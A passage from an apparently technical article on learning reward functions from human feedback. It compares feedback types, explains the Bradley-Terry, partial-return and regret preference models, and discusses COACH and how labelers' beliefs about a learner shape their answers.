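In a sentence, a person can give the reason that a comparison leaves out, for example "keep the cup away from my laptop, but you can come close to me". It is difficult to turn such a sentence into something a learner can use.

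Shankar and colleagues had participants watch videos of the robot working with its default settings and say what they thought. A language model sorted each remark into physical and psychological needs, using a standard framework from occupational therapy, and then wrote decision trees for the robot's speed, distance and notifications. It did this ten times, and a second language model checked the candidates for structural faults, such as a branch that led nowhere, and chose the one with the fewest. Participants took 6 minutes 16 seconds on average, about 2 minutes longer than with the questionnaire, but rated the mental and physical demand lower. Occupational therapists judged the rules safe and true to what people wanted.

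The output was a set of rules for the robot, not a reward, so no learner trained on it. But the approach separates what the person wants from how a particular robot moves, which should make it easier to reuse. It still depends on which robot people watched, because "slower" means slower than the default, and would mean a different speed after a video of a faster robot.

A *rubric* is a more structured instruction that lists criteria and how to score each one. For the coffee task, it might give 5 points for a level cup and take off 3 for passing over the laptop. A person or a language model then scores each run. A rubric makes the reasons for a score explicit, but its writer has to choose the criteria and points in advance, and doing that well is much of the work of writing a reward by hand.

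### Comparing and combining kinds of feedback

Larian and colleagues compared four kinds of feedback by how many possible rewards each one ruled out. With five pieces of feedback in a small gridworld, demonstrations ruled out the most, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out the most. A demonstration shows only that one route is better than others from the same starting point, while comparisons can rank any two routes, including two bad ones.

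This ranking counts a demonstration and a comparison as equal effort, and it is based on a teacher who never makes a mistake. A real person might answer several comparisons in the time it takes to give one demonstration. The order also changed with the task. When Larian and colleagues picked questions at random in gridworlds with lava, emergency stops did better than comparisons, because stops happened just before the lava and random pairs of routes rarely differed in whether they touched it.

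Larian and colleagues also proved that unlimited feedback can leave the reward uncertain if it all comes from one environment. Suppose the person always sits right behind the laptop, so the robot's distances to the person and the laptop rise and fall together. No demonstration or comparison in that room can show which distance matters. A reward based on either distance would work for another learner in that room, but the wrong one could lead to a serious mistake in a room with an unattended laptop. They therefore choose the environments before the questions. On layouts held back for testing, the resulting rewards led to perfect or nearly perfect behaviour, while rewards learned from random selection left clear errors.

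Metz and colleagues trained agents on six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments, mostly walking robots and highway driving. They trained each reward model on 10,000 pieces of feedback. Comparisons had no general advantage. Descriptions, which give a value to a whole group of similar situations, usually gave the best results, though demonstrations did best in one swimming task. Averaging the six reward models matched the best single kind of feedback for one walking robot, but did no better than the average single kind for another.

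A program generated all of this feedback from the true reward. The simulated descriptions contained the average true reward of each group of situations, which is far more than a person's sentence would provide, so their lead is weak evidence of how well real descriptions would work. All the agents trained on the reward models used the same algorithm, PPO. The study does show that a reward model's correlation with the true reward poorly predicts how well agents will do. Some models with a low correlation trained a humanoid robot almost to expert level, while others with a high correlation trained a four-legged robot poorly.

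Merker and colleagues make a stronger case for combining feedback, because they use comparisons to fill in what demonstrations missed. In the earlier *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot named the feature it was unsure about and asked for more demonstrations. Merker and colleagues object that this asks people to demonstrate again what they had struggled to show. Their robot sorts the features into three groups after the first demonstrations. It keeps its estimates for features that people demonstrated consistently, and assumes that features a language model classifies as irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple, have weights near zero. For the rest, it discards its estimates and learns new ones from comparisons. In the coffee task, it would show two routes that differ mainly in their distance from the person, and tell the labeler to focus on that distance.

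In simulation, this recovered the reward up to 30.8% better than the standard way of choosing comparisons, with the largest gains when the robot could ask only a few questions. In the user study, the better starting point and the explanations each helped, and they helped more together. The method assumes that labelers follow the instruction completely. If someone asked to judge only the distance to the person also reacts to a tilted cup, the robot will attribute that reaction to distance.

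### How much of this AI can do

Language models can now give most of these kinds of feedback themselves. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, learn a reward for a small language model from 4,000 demonstrations. Although the title refers to imitating humans, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations. A second model scored every answer for helpfulness and harmlessness, and a third decided whether the trained model's answers were better than the original's. People supplied the dataset of prompts, chose the two audiences (adults and children), and listed the eight features for the reward to use.

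Their method trains a classifier D to tell demonstrations from the learner's own answers using those features φ, and rewards the learner for answers that look like demonstrations:

r = log D(φ)

Copying the demonstrations produced a model that beat the original in 79.0% of decided comparisons. Further training on the learned reward raised this to 85.8%, while further training on the helpfulness and harmlessness scores alone lowered it to 73.8%. So, at least by the AI judge's ratings, the AI-written scores were a worse training target than a reward learned from how those scores looked in good answers.

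As the learner improves, Wiliński and colleagues retrain the classifier on the learner's latest answers. This stops the reward from favouring differences that no longer exist, but it also makes the final reward specific to that learner. A new model with different faults would need a different classifier, even though it could use the same demonstrations.

Other methods divide the work between people and AI differently. In Constitutional AI, which Oprea and Bâra describe as a way to reduce the need for human labels, people write principles and a model applies them to pairs of answers. Kwon and colleagues' language-model judge needed one human example with an explanation. In the kitchen study, the reactions had to come from the people who would live with the robot. The AI judge checked only whether the rules were well formed, so therapists still had to check whether the rules were correct. These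 cases suggest that AI can take over repetitive scoring sooner than it can decide what the scores should measure, though they don't establish how much human labelling remains across the industry.

### Choosing a kind of feedback

| Feedback | What it shows about the coffee task | What it leaves open | How it can become tied to one learner | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | A whole route that works | Whether a detour was a wish or a limitation | It reflects the demonstrator's body, skill and controls | People can do the task well and time allows only a few examples |
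| Live praise and punishment | Which movements the trainer likes | Which feature earned the praise | It depends on the learner's behaviour and how far ahead it looks | A quick result matters more than a reusable reward |
| Comparisons | Which of two routes is better | Why, and by how much | It covers only behaviour in the videos | People can judge the task but not perform it |
| Rankings | The order of several routes | Whether any of them is good | It covers only the routes on offer | Clips are short and easy to remember |
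| Ratings | Roughly how good each route is | What the scale means to each person | Standards may rise as the learner improves | Labelers share clear reference points |
| Corrections and stops | What to change, or when to stop | Whether the change was enough | People respond to this robot's mistakes | The robot is nearly right, or mistakes are dangerous |
| Written instructions and rubrics | The reasons behind a preference | Exact weights and unforeseen cases | Words such as "slower" refer to the robot people saw | People can name what matters |
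| AI-written labels | How a model applies the criteria | Whether the criteria match what people want | The labelling method may adapt to one learner's answers | There are many cases to score and people can check a sample |

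## Turning comparisons into a reward function

To fit a reward model to comparisons, researchers need a formula for how people choose. If people choose in some other way, the fitted rewards can mean something different from what the researchers think. This affects whether the rewards will work for another learner or in another environment.

### The loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, introduced the version that most later work follows. Four phases repeat throughout training:

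1. The current policy acts, and the program records its behaviour.
2. The program shows a labeler pairs of segments as clips of one to two seconds. The labeler picks the better one, calls them equal or says they can't be compared, in which case the program drops the pair.
3. The program fits the reward model to all the answers so far.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy, with the reward model supplying the rewards.

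The phases run at the same time, so the policy keeps training while answers arrive. Labelers took three to five seconds per answer, and with about 700 answers the policy nearly matched one trained on the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks. With 900 answers, given in under an hour, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips, which are hard to describe with a handwritten reward.

Collecting answers throughout training matters because the policy changes as it trains. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the answers at the start, agents playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the game, and the policy optimised that part.

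### From answers to numbers

Let R̂(σ) be the sum of the reward model's outputs over a segment σ. Christiano and colleagues assume that a labeler prefers segment 1 to segment 2 with probability

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = exp(R̂(σ₁)) / [exp(R̂(σ₁)) + exp(R̂(σ₂))] = 1 / (1 + exp(R̂(σ₂) − R̂(σ₁)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Chess ratings work similarly. The difference between two players' ratings determines the chance that one beats the other. For rewards, a difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73% and 2 gives 88%.

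Fitting the model means choosing rewards that minimise the *cross-entropy loss* over all the answers:

loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) + μ₂ log P(σ₂ ≻ σ₁)]

If the labeler chose segment 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. For a tie, both are ½. Suppose the model currently scores segment 1 higher by 2. If the labeler chose segment 1, the pair adds −log 0.88, or 0.13, to the loss. If the labeler chose segment 2, it adds 2.13, and the optimiser changes the rewards more.

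The reward model needs many comparisons to learn which steps made a segment good, because it learns this from the kinds of steps that appear more often in the preferred segments.

### Two ideas of what people judge

The sum of the rewards inside a segment is its *partial return*. A labeler who judges by partial return ignores where the segment started and what is about to happen when it ends. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car speeding towards a brick wall. One clip stops just before the crash, and another shows a car scraping the wall as it escapes. The first has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

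Their alternative is *regret*, which measures how far a segment's decisions fall short of the best ones:

regret(σ) = Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)] = −Σ A\*(s, a)

The sums run over the steps of the segment, and the asterisks refer to the best possible policy. Regret takes the place of the sum of rewards in the choice formula, with the sign reversed because less regret is better:

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret(σ₁) − regret(σ₂)))

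When actions have predictable results, the values of the intermediate states cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping. Regret is then the value of the first state minus the sum of the rewards collected and the value of the last state.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) compares two segments, each two steps long, from a task with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal. Suppose both segments start five steps from the goal, and one moves away from it while the other moves closer.

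| | Moves away | Moves towards |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| Value of the first state | −5 | −5 |
| Value of the last state | −7 | −3 |
| Regret | −5 + 2 + 7 = 4 | −5 + 2 + 3 = 0 |

Under partial return, the two segments are equally good, so the labeler has a 50% chance of picking either one. Under regret, the labeler has a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or about 98%, of picking the one that moves towards the goal. This probability depends on the scale of the reward. With a reward of −0.1 per step, the regrets would be 0.4 and 0, and the probability would fall to about 60%. Fitting the scale therefore amounts to estimating how consistently people choose.

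*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a formula between these two, the *bootstrapped return*, which adds the value of the last state to the partial return but ignores that of the first state. This gives the same 98% in the example but can go wrong when the starting points differ. Suppose the segment that moves away starts two steps from the goal and ends four steps away, while the other starts ten steps away and ends eight away. Their bootstrapped returns are −6 and −10, so the formula now gives 98% to the segment with the bad decisions.

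The regret formula assumes that people recognise good decisions and care about the decision rather than luck, so they would not prefer a clip of someone buying a lottery ticket just because the ticket won. Labelers may also judge a segment against what they believe the agent can do rather than against the best possible behaviour. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) examines this possibility.

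### Which formula fits people better

In the 2022 paper, Knox and colleagues tested both formulas on human answers about a delivery van in a 10 × 10 grid. The van earns 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, which ends the run. An ordinary move subtracts 1 point, and brick roads, coins and roadblocks change the score slightly.

The researchers recruited 143 people online, explained the rewards to them as sums of money and let them practise driving the van. Each person then judged 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments. The researchers dropped 58 people who did badly in a comprehension test and another 35 who had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

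Because the researchers knew the true reward, they could compute each segment's partial return and regret exactly. They fitted only a scale factor for each formula and measured the loss on answers they had held back:

| Formula | Cross-entropy loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 |
| Partial return, first state and last state, with fitted weights | 0.548 |

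Regret fits better, but neither formula predicts individual answers well. A formula that gave about 56% probability to each answer people gave would have a loss of 0.573, and 0.620 corresponds to about 54%. Ties account for some of the loss, since each tie adds at least 0.693 whatever the prediction. The researchers also deliberately included many pairs on which the two formulas disagree, so the gap between their losses might be smaller for randomly chosen pairs.

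With the weight on partial return set to 1, the fitted weights were 0.94 for the value of a segment's last state and −0.53 for the value of its first state. Under the regret model these weights would be 1 and −1, and under bootstrapped return they would be 1 and 0. People evidently cared about where a segment led almost as much as about the rewards inside it, but they adjusted for its starting point only about half as much as they would under the regret model.

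I find this convincing evidence against partial return, at least for this task. It is weaker evidence for regret in general, because the participants had learned the exact reward. The van also always moved as intended, so the task couldn't test whether people prefer good decisions to lucky outcomes.

Regret, the better formula, also produced better rewards when there were few answers. Knox and colleagues fitted rewards to subsets of the human answers and computed the best policy for each. With about 18 to 90 answers, regret led to nearly optimal driving more often than partial return did. With the full set, both formulas led to nearly optimal driving. They also simulated answers in 100 random gridworlds, where each formula learned from answers it had generated itself. With 30 answers, regret led to nearly optimal behaviour in 83 gridworlds and partial return in 73. With 3,000 answers, the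 numbers were 96 and 91.

Comparing whole runs makes the choice of formula matter less. If two runs start in the same state, continue to the end and involve no chance, the two formulas give identical predictions. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses whole runs for its simulated labels because partial-return labels on short segments don't match human judgements. But with a long run, it is harder to tell which part led to the preference.

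### What regret costs to compute

Computing a partial return only requires adding up the reward model's outputs. Computing regret also requires the values of states under the best policy for the current reward model. Every update to the reward model can change that policy, so an exact method would have to solve the task again after each update.

Knox and colleagues avoided this with *successor features*. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as moves, coins and deliveries, and computed in advance how much of each feature a given policy would accumulate from each state. Suppose a policy is expected to make 10 moves, collect 2 coins and complete 1 delivery. With weights of −1, 1 and 50, its value is −10 + 2 + 50 = 42. If the weights change to −2, 5 and 50, its value can be recalculated as −20 + 10 + 50 = 40 without running the policy again.

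They did this for 70 policies, each optimal for some randomly generated reward, and estimated the best possible value with a smoothed maximum over the 70. They had removed any policy that was also optimal for the true reward, so that the method could not succeed just by picking it from the list.

This was still slower than using partial return, and the loss repeatedly fell and then spiked, so the researchers kept the reward that had reached the lowest loss during training. The delivery task had only six features. A task with video or text would need learned features and a good selection of policies, and Knox and colleagues describe both as open problems.

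Other methods skip the reward model. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses contrastive preference learning, which assumes that people answer by regret and fits a policy directly to their answers. *SP3O* (2026) instead uses a formula that falls between partial return and regret. These methods avoid having to compute regret, but they don't produce a reward that could be used to train a different learner.

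### Mistaking advantage for reward

Many systems still assume partial return. In the 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues worked out what such a system learns if people actually answer by regret. Both formulas have the same form:

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(Σ g(σ₂) − Σ g(σ₁)))

Here g gives a number to each step, and fitting finds the g that best explains the answers. The fitted g approximates the reward if people judge by partial return, but it approximates the optimal advantage A\* if they judge by regret, even though the code and loss are the same. In the second case, the learner adds up advantages as if they were rewards.

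If the fitted advantages are exact, using them as rewards does no harm in the original environment. On the five-position bicycle track, with no discounting, riding forward has an advantage of 0 and riding back an advantage of −2, so a rider who treats these numbers as rewards should never turn back.

The same holds in general because the best action in every state has an advantage of exactly 0 and all other actions have negative advantages. The highest possible return is therefore 0 from any state, and the agent can reach it only by choosing a best action every time. With future values of 0, the discount factor γ drops out:

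Q(s, a) = A\*(s, a) + γ · 0 = A\*(s, a)

Short-sighted and far-sighted learners therefore end up with the same best policy, unlike the agents that Knox and Stone trained on predicted praise.

Using the optimal advantage as a reward is also equivalent to potential-based shaping with the best policy's value function, which is the ideal potential. In 100 gridworlds, Q-learning learned faster from advantages fitted to 100,000 simulated answers than from the true reward. Knox and colleagues suggest this could explain why methods that assume partial return work so well even though the assumption fits people poorly.

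Christiano and colleagues observed that labelers judging the racing game Enduro tended to favour any progress towards overtaking another car. Agents trained on the labelers' answers did better than agents trained on the game's own score.

### Errors and loops

Real fitted advantages contain errors, and one kind of error is invisible in the answers. If both segments have the same length, adding a constant to every step raises both totals equally, so all the predicted probabilities stay the same. On the bicycle track, these two sets of numbers fit such answers equally well:

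| | Forward | Back | Round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact advantage | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| With 1.5 added | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

With the second set, the rider does best by never arriving, like Klassen's rider with a bonus for forward moves. If a constant instead makes every loop lose reward, an agent that is supposed to keep going, such as a patrol robot, does best by ending the run as soon as it can.

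Knox and colleagues checked this in 1,080 runs across 90 gridworlds. In each run they compared an agent that added up the fitted advantages with one that took the action with the highest advantage in each state. Added constants don't affect the second agent, since forward has a higher advantage than back in both rows of the table. The two agents performed differently in only 75 runs, so this error was uncommon in these small gridworlds with simulated answers. In 73 of the 75, the researchers could predict which agent did better from the sign of the most rewarding loop's total and whether the task was supposed to end.

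The researchers prefer the second agent if people answer by regret, but if people answer by partial return, that agent would maximize only the next reward. A remedy that works under either assumption is to include some segments in which the run ends early and to fix the reward after the end at zero. Adding a constant to the reward then no longer changes every segment's total by the same amount.

In the delivery study, partial return worked only with this remedy. On a scale where 0 means random driving and 1 the best possible, partial return scored −12.7 without the segments that ended early, while regret scored 0.999. With those segments included, both were nearly optimal on the full set of answers. The remedy assumes that people see the time after a run as worth nothing, which may be wrong if, for example, the robot could move on to another useful job.

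Language models mostly avoid the problem of loops. In the systems that Knox and colleagues discuss, including InstructGPT, labelers compare single responses, and training maximizes the score of each response without counting later turns in the conversation. This is the right way to use an advantage, though it would be a strange way to use a reward in a long conversation. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that people judge unfinished chains of reasoning by where they are likely to lead.

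### When the environment changes

An advantage function shows which action is best in the environment where people gave their answers, so it depends on how that environment works. Suppose someone swaps the bicycle's controls, so that the "forward" action moves it back and the "back" action moves it forward. The original reward of −1 per move and 100 for arriving still describes the task, and a new learner could use it to discover the swap. But the fitted advantages are still 0 for "forward" and −2 for "back", so a new learner that trains on them will keep choosing "forward" and stay at the wrong end of the track.

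The problem arises because the reward model attaches its numbers to actions. If it had instead given 0 for getting closer to the goal and −2 for getting further away, the numbers would have been ordinary potential-based shaping and would still have worked after the swap.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) met this problem when learning rewards from demonstrations in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They showed that their method learns the optimal advantage if the reward can depend on the action, so they also tried a version whose reward could depend only on the state. In one test, they learned a reward in a maze where the agent had to pass a wall on the left, then moved the wall so that the agent had to pass on the right. Only the state-only reward consistently got a new agent to the goal. The rewards that could depend on the action encouraged the agent to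 take the old route, which was now blocked.

In another test, they learned a reward from a four-legged robot and then disabled and shrank two of its legs. With the state-based reward, the altered robot learned a new crawling gait and scored 130, compared with 316 with the true reward. With the other methods, it did not move forward.

A reward restricted to states can't directly penalise a wasteful or rough action. On a running task where the environment stayed the same, the state-based version scored 892 and the action-based version 1,840. These experiments used demonstrations from trained agents, so they don't show how often human comparisons would cause the same failure.

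Knox and colleagues tested, in 100 new grids with the same true reward, the rewards learned from people's answers about the delivery task. The two formulas did about equally well with some amounts of data, but with about 90 and about 360 answers, partial return failed to produce nearly optimal behaviour roughly twice as often. The reward model used features such as coins and sheep, which mean the same thing in every grid, so it had little ability to memorise the best route through the original grid. The test was therefore probably easier than it would be for a large neural network.

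### What comparisons leave undetermined

Even unlimited answers may not determine the reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what different kinds of feedback can reveal in principle. People's answers determine the reward of every step that can occur if people follow the Bradley–Terry formula with partial return, we know how noisy their choices are, and they compare every possible pair of segments, including segments of different lengths. For example, if people choose one segment over another 73% of the time, its partial return must be higher by 1.

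People who never make mistakes reveal less, because their answers show which of two segments is better but not by how much. In an example from the 2022 paper by Knox and colleagues, an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10. The gamble is better because it is worth 0.5 on average. If the prize were 9, the gamble would be worth −0.5 and the safe action would be better. A person who compares outcomes perfectly gives the same answers in both cases, ranking the win first, the safe result second and the loss last.

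Knox and colleagues proved that regret-based answers don't have this problem. With unlimited answers of this kind, the best policies can always be identified, whether or not people make mistakes. But this guarantee covers only the environment in which people answered. Skalse and colleagues proved that if feedback depends on the reward only through Q values, as regret does, it may give no information about the reward of actions whose results change in a new environment. Their theorem relies on letting the reward depend on the state that an action leads to. So regret-based answers can be much less informative about the reward than about the best policies in the original environment.

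Whether an ambiguity matters depends on how people will use the reward:

| What the answers may leave open | Harmless if | Matters if |
|---|---|---|
| The scale of the reward | The learner finds the best policy at any scale | The learner's settings suit only rewards of a certain size |
| A constant added to every step | All runs have the same length | Runs can end early |
| Potential-based shaping | The discount factor stays the same and training is long enough | The discount factor changes or training stops early |
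| The discount factor, with one-step segments | The fitted function is an exact advantage | It is an ordinary reward |
| Rewards for steps that can't occur | The environment stays the same | A change makes those steps possible |

Each item in the first three rows can make a reward specific to one learner. Fu and colleagues note that deep reinforcement learning algorithms are often sensitive to the size of rewards, so two reward models that explain the answers equally well could suit different algorithms. Similarly, Skalse and colleagues note that for learners that don't find the best policy, a learned reward would be safer if it ranked all policies correctly and not only the best ones.

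The effect of a new discount factor on shaping takes one line of algebra. Suppose the learned reward includes shaping that suits a discount factor γ₁, and a new learner uses γ₂. The shaping term splits into two parts:

γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′)

The part in square brackets is harmless for the new learner. The rest rewards entering states with a high potential, or penalizes it if γ₂ is larger than γ₁, and can change the best policy. An exact advantage function is an exception only in the sense that the new learner ends up with the policy that was best under the old discount factor.

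### Choices still made by trial and error

Learning a reward from comparisons still requires people to choose many settings. Christiano and colleagues averaged three reward models, which early experiments had suggested would help. They adjusted the penalty on large network weights until the loss on held-out comparisons was 1.1 to 1.5 times the training loss. They also normalized the learned rewards to average zero, because the comparisons don't determine what constant to add to them, and made all runs the same length.

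Another of their settings assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time. This keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%, so a single misclick can't add more than about 3 to the loss. Knox and colleagues tried adding random answers to both formulas, fitting the percentage to the delivery data, and found that neither formula improved.

Their own method needed tuning too. They used a learning rate of 2 and 30,000 passes through the data for partial return, and a learning rate of 0.5 and 5,000 passes for regret. They chose these settings using simulated answers on the delivery task, which they then also used for the human data. For a later comparison in random gridworlds, they picked learning rates by how often the fitted reward led to nearly optimal behaviour. Both procedures require the true reward, which is unavailable to anyone who needs to learn one.

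Without a true reward to check against, a designer may train an agent, watch it and change the settings until it behaves well. This brings back the risk of overfitting the reward to one learner, even though nobody writes the reward by hand. Christiano and colleagues limited that risk when training backflips by keeping the settings from their earlier experiments. They mostly used reinforcement learning settings that already worked well on ordinary tasks, and adjusted only how strongly one of the algorithms encouraged exploration.

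## How people's beliefs about the learner shape their answers

Under both partial return and regret, a labeler's answer depends only on the segments and the task, not on what the labeler thinks of the learner. But someone who has watched a dog fail all morning may praise it for a step that would get a better dog scolded. If people answer like this, their feedback depends partly on one learner's progress, and a reward model fitted to it may not suit another learner.

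### One step, three dogs

MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with a virtual dog. Online participants had to teach it to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green squares. At the start, the researchers told participants that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good", and showed them examples of each. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs took a detour around them, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route. After every step, participants moved a slider whose labels ranged from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats. The researchers converted its position to a number from −50 to 50.

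The dog actually followed a script and ignored the feedback. It lived up to its label on the first two walks, then took the alright route on the third. All participants therefore judged the same first step on the third walk, but after different histories:

| Earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback | Advantage of the detour (invented values) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 6 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 0 |
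| Good | −10.8 | −18 | −4 |

The last column assumes that walking through the green squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest permitted route 10. The advantage is the value of the detour minus the value of what the dog usually does, so it is 6 − 0 for a bad dog, 6 − 6 for an alright one and 6 − 10 for a good one. An ordinary reward function would give the step the same number in all three rows. The optimal advantage, which the regret model uses, would too, because it always compares the detour with the best route.

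The change from praise to punishment therefore suggests that people judge a step against the learner's current policy. But their feedback matched the advantage only roughly. An exact match would have given alright dogs about zero, but they received clearly negative feedback, statistically indistinguishable from the feedback for good dogs. Participants with an alright dog had already given feedback on two identical walks with no effect, so some may have been punishing it for not learning.

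### Learning directly from relative feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm for this kind of feedback, called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). It resembles A2C, but uses the trainer's feedback f in place of the network that estimates values:

Δθ = α · f · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, α is the learning rate, and the gradient is the direction that makes action a more likely in state s. Praise makes the action more likely, punishment makes it less likely, and no feedback leaves the policy unchanged. MacGlashan and colleagues showed that if the feedback on average equals the action's advantage, these updates lead to a policy that no small change can improve.

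The advantage also fits some habits of animal trainers. Suppose the right action is worth 10 and the only alternative is worth 0. A dog that picks at random can expect 5, so the right action has an advantage of 5. Once the dog picks correctly 90% of the time, it can expect 9, and the advantage falls to 1. A trainer who bases praise on the advantage will therefore praise less as the dog improves, and can stop once it has learned.

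TAMER, the earlier system that predicts praise, handles fading praise badly because it treats each signal as a sample of a fixed quantity. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this with a small wheeled robot. They used many rapid rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When the robot was shown both objects, it correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it a single reward. This was less than TAMER had predicted, so TAMER lowered its estimate for staying still, and the robot drove forward. With COACH, any reward for staying still makes the robot more likely to stay still.

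The same robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, it learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that built on earlier lessons. In one of those, the trainer taught the robot to follow a ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then gave a large reward that strengthened the whole sequence. The trainer was one of the researchers and knew how COACH worked, so the demonstration doesn't show how well other people would do.

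*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes a version for neural networks. The researchers tested it in the video game Minecraft. Each signal was +1, 0 or −1, so it gave only the direction of the change. They had to raise the assumed reaction time from 0.2 seconds for the wheeled robot to just over a second, a setting they describe as specific to the trainer and the task.

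A trainer may give feedback other than advantages. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) considered two alternatives: feedback that equals the immediate reward, and feedback of 1 for a correct action and 0 for any other. They found that COACH can settle on a poor policy with either of these or with advantages, partly because it ignores discounting. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 now or 2 in ten steps, with γ = 0.9. The later reward is worth 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.7, so the agent should take the 1, but an algorithm that ignores discounting will wait. Shah and colleagues added the discount and proved that the new version converges with all three kinds of feedback, provided the trainer is consistent.

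COACH changes the policy directly and produces no reward model, so its feedback can't train another learner without further work. Fitting a reward model to that feedback would be risky if the learner improved while people were giving feedback. With the invented values above, the detour gets 6 while the dog performs poorly and −4 once it performs well. Averaging three early signals and one late one gives the detour a reward of 3.5, while averaging one early signal and three late ones gives −1.5. The reward for the detour would then depend on how quickly the first dog learned.

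### Beliefs in the preference model

To give feedback relative to the learner's policy, trainers need to know that policy. MacGlashan and colleagues note that in practice people estimate it by watching, so what matters is the policy they believe the learner has. Dandekar and colleagues build this belief into a preference model in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

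In their main example, an agent chooses between a safe step and a risky one. The safe step leads to a payoff of 0. After the risky step, the agent gets 1 if it makes the right move and −1 if it makes the wrong one. If it makes the wrong move with probability ε, the risky step is worth

Q(risky) = (1 − ε) · 1 + ε · (−1) = 1 − 2ε

The expected value of the risky step is 0.8 for an agent that errs 10% of the time and −0.6 for one that errs 80% of the time. The risky step is the better choice only if the agent errs less than half the time. Two labelers who want the same outcomes can therefore give opposite answers if they disagree about the agent's skill.

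The belief-based model keeps the usual choice formula but uses the values of the policy that the labeler believes the agent will follow. Call this policy B. For two actions in the same state, the formula is

P(a₁ ≻ a₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(Q^B(s, a₂) − Q^B(s, a₁)))

A labeler who believes the agent never errs chooses the risky step with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. The probability falls to 69% if the labeler expects errors 10% of the time, and to 35% if the labeler expects them 80% of the time. The regret model is the special case in which every labeler expects the agent to make no errors from then on.

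An analyst who fits a reward without knowing what labelers believe about the agent can badly misread their answers. Suppose labelers expect the agent to err 80% of the time and so choose the risky step 35% of the time. An analyst who assumes they expected perfect play will conclude that the risky step, followed by the right move, is worth −0.6, so the fitted reward will penalise success. An analyst who knows the labelers' belief, and knows that a wrong move has a reward of −1, can solve 0.2g − 0.8 = −0.6 for the value g of success and get the correct answer of 1.

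### A bound on the damage, and a gap in its proof

Dandekar and colleagues also ask what labelers should ideally believe. Their main theoretical result limits how much return the trained policy can lose when the labelers' beliefs differ from an ideal belief by δ:

loss ≤ δ / (1 − γ)

Each decision loses at most δ, so the discounted losses add up to at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 the limit is 10δ, and with γ = 0.99 it is 100δ. The bound includes only δ and γ, so it can hold only if there are no other sources of error. Labelers have to give enough answers to reveal their preferences, and training has to turn those preferences into a policy without adding errors. The discount factor γ must also be below 1.

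The proof misapplies δ. The theorem defines δ as the smallest gap between the labelers' belief and an ideal belief that doesn't come from the trained policy. But the proof applies δ to the trained policy's own values, which can be quite different.

The risky step shows how much this can matter. Suppose the agent errs 10% of the time, and any belief that leads to the right answer counts as ideal. A belief in errors 49.5% of the time is then ideal, because it makes the risky step worth 0.01, slightly more than the safe one. A labeler who believes the agent errs 50.5% of the time values the risky step at −0.01 and prefers the safe one. The gap between the two beliefs is 0.02, so with γ = 0.9 the bound allows a loss of 0.2. But an agent that follows the labeler's preference gets 0 instead of 0.8. (Discounting the payoff by one step would shrink all these numbers equally.)

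The argument works if the ideal belief has the same values as the trained policy. Otherwise, δ must also include the difference between those values. But labelers can't easily know the trained policy's values, because that policy depends on the answers they are about to give. The theorem gives a good reason to expect that accurate beliefs help, but unless the values match, I wouldn't use δ/(1 − γ) to calculate how much harm inaccurate ones can do.

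### Evidence from gridworlds and driving

Dandekar and colleagues tested the idea in gridworlds with simulated labelers, varying both how noisy the agent's behaviour was and how noisy the labelers believed it to be. Results were often worse when labelers believed the agent was perfect than when they had a realistic view of it. Results were best when the labelers' belief matched the agent's actual noise, except at a noise level of 0.1, where a mismatched belief did better.

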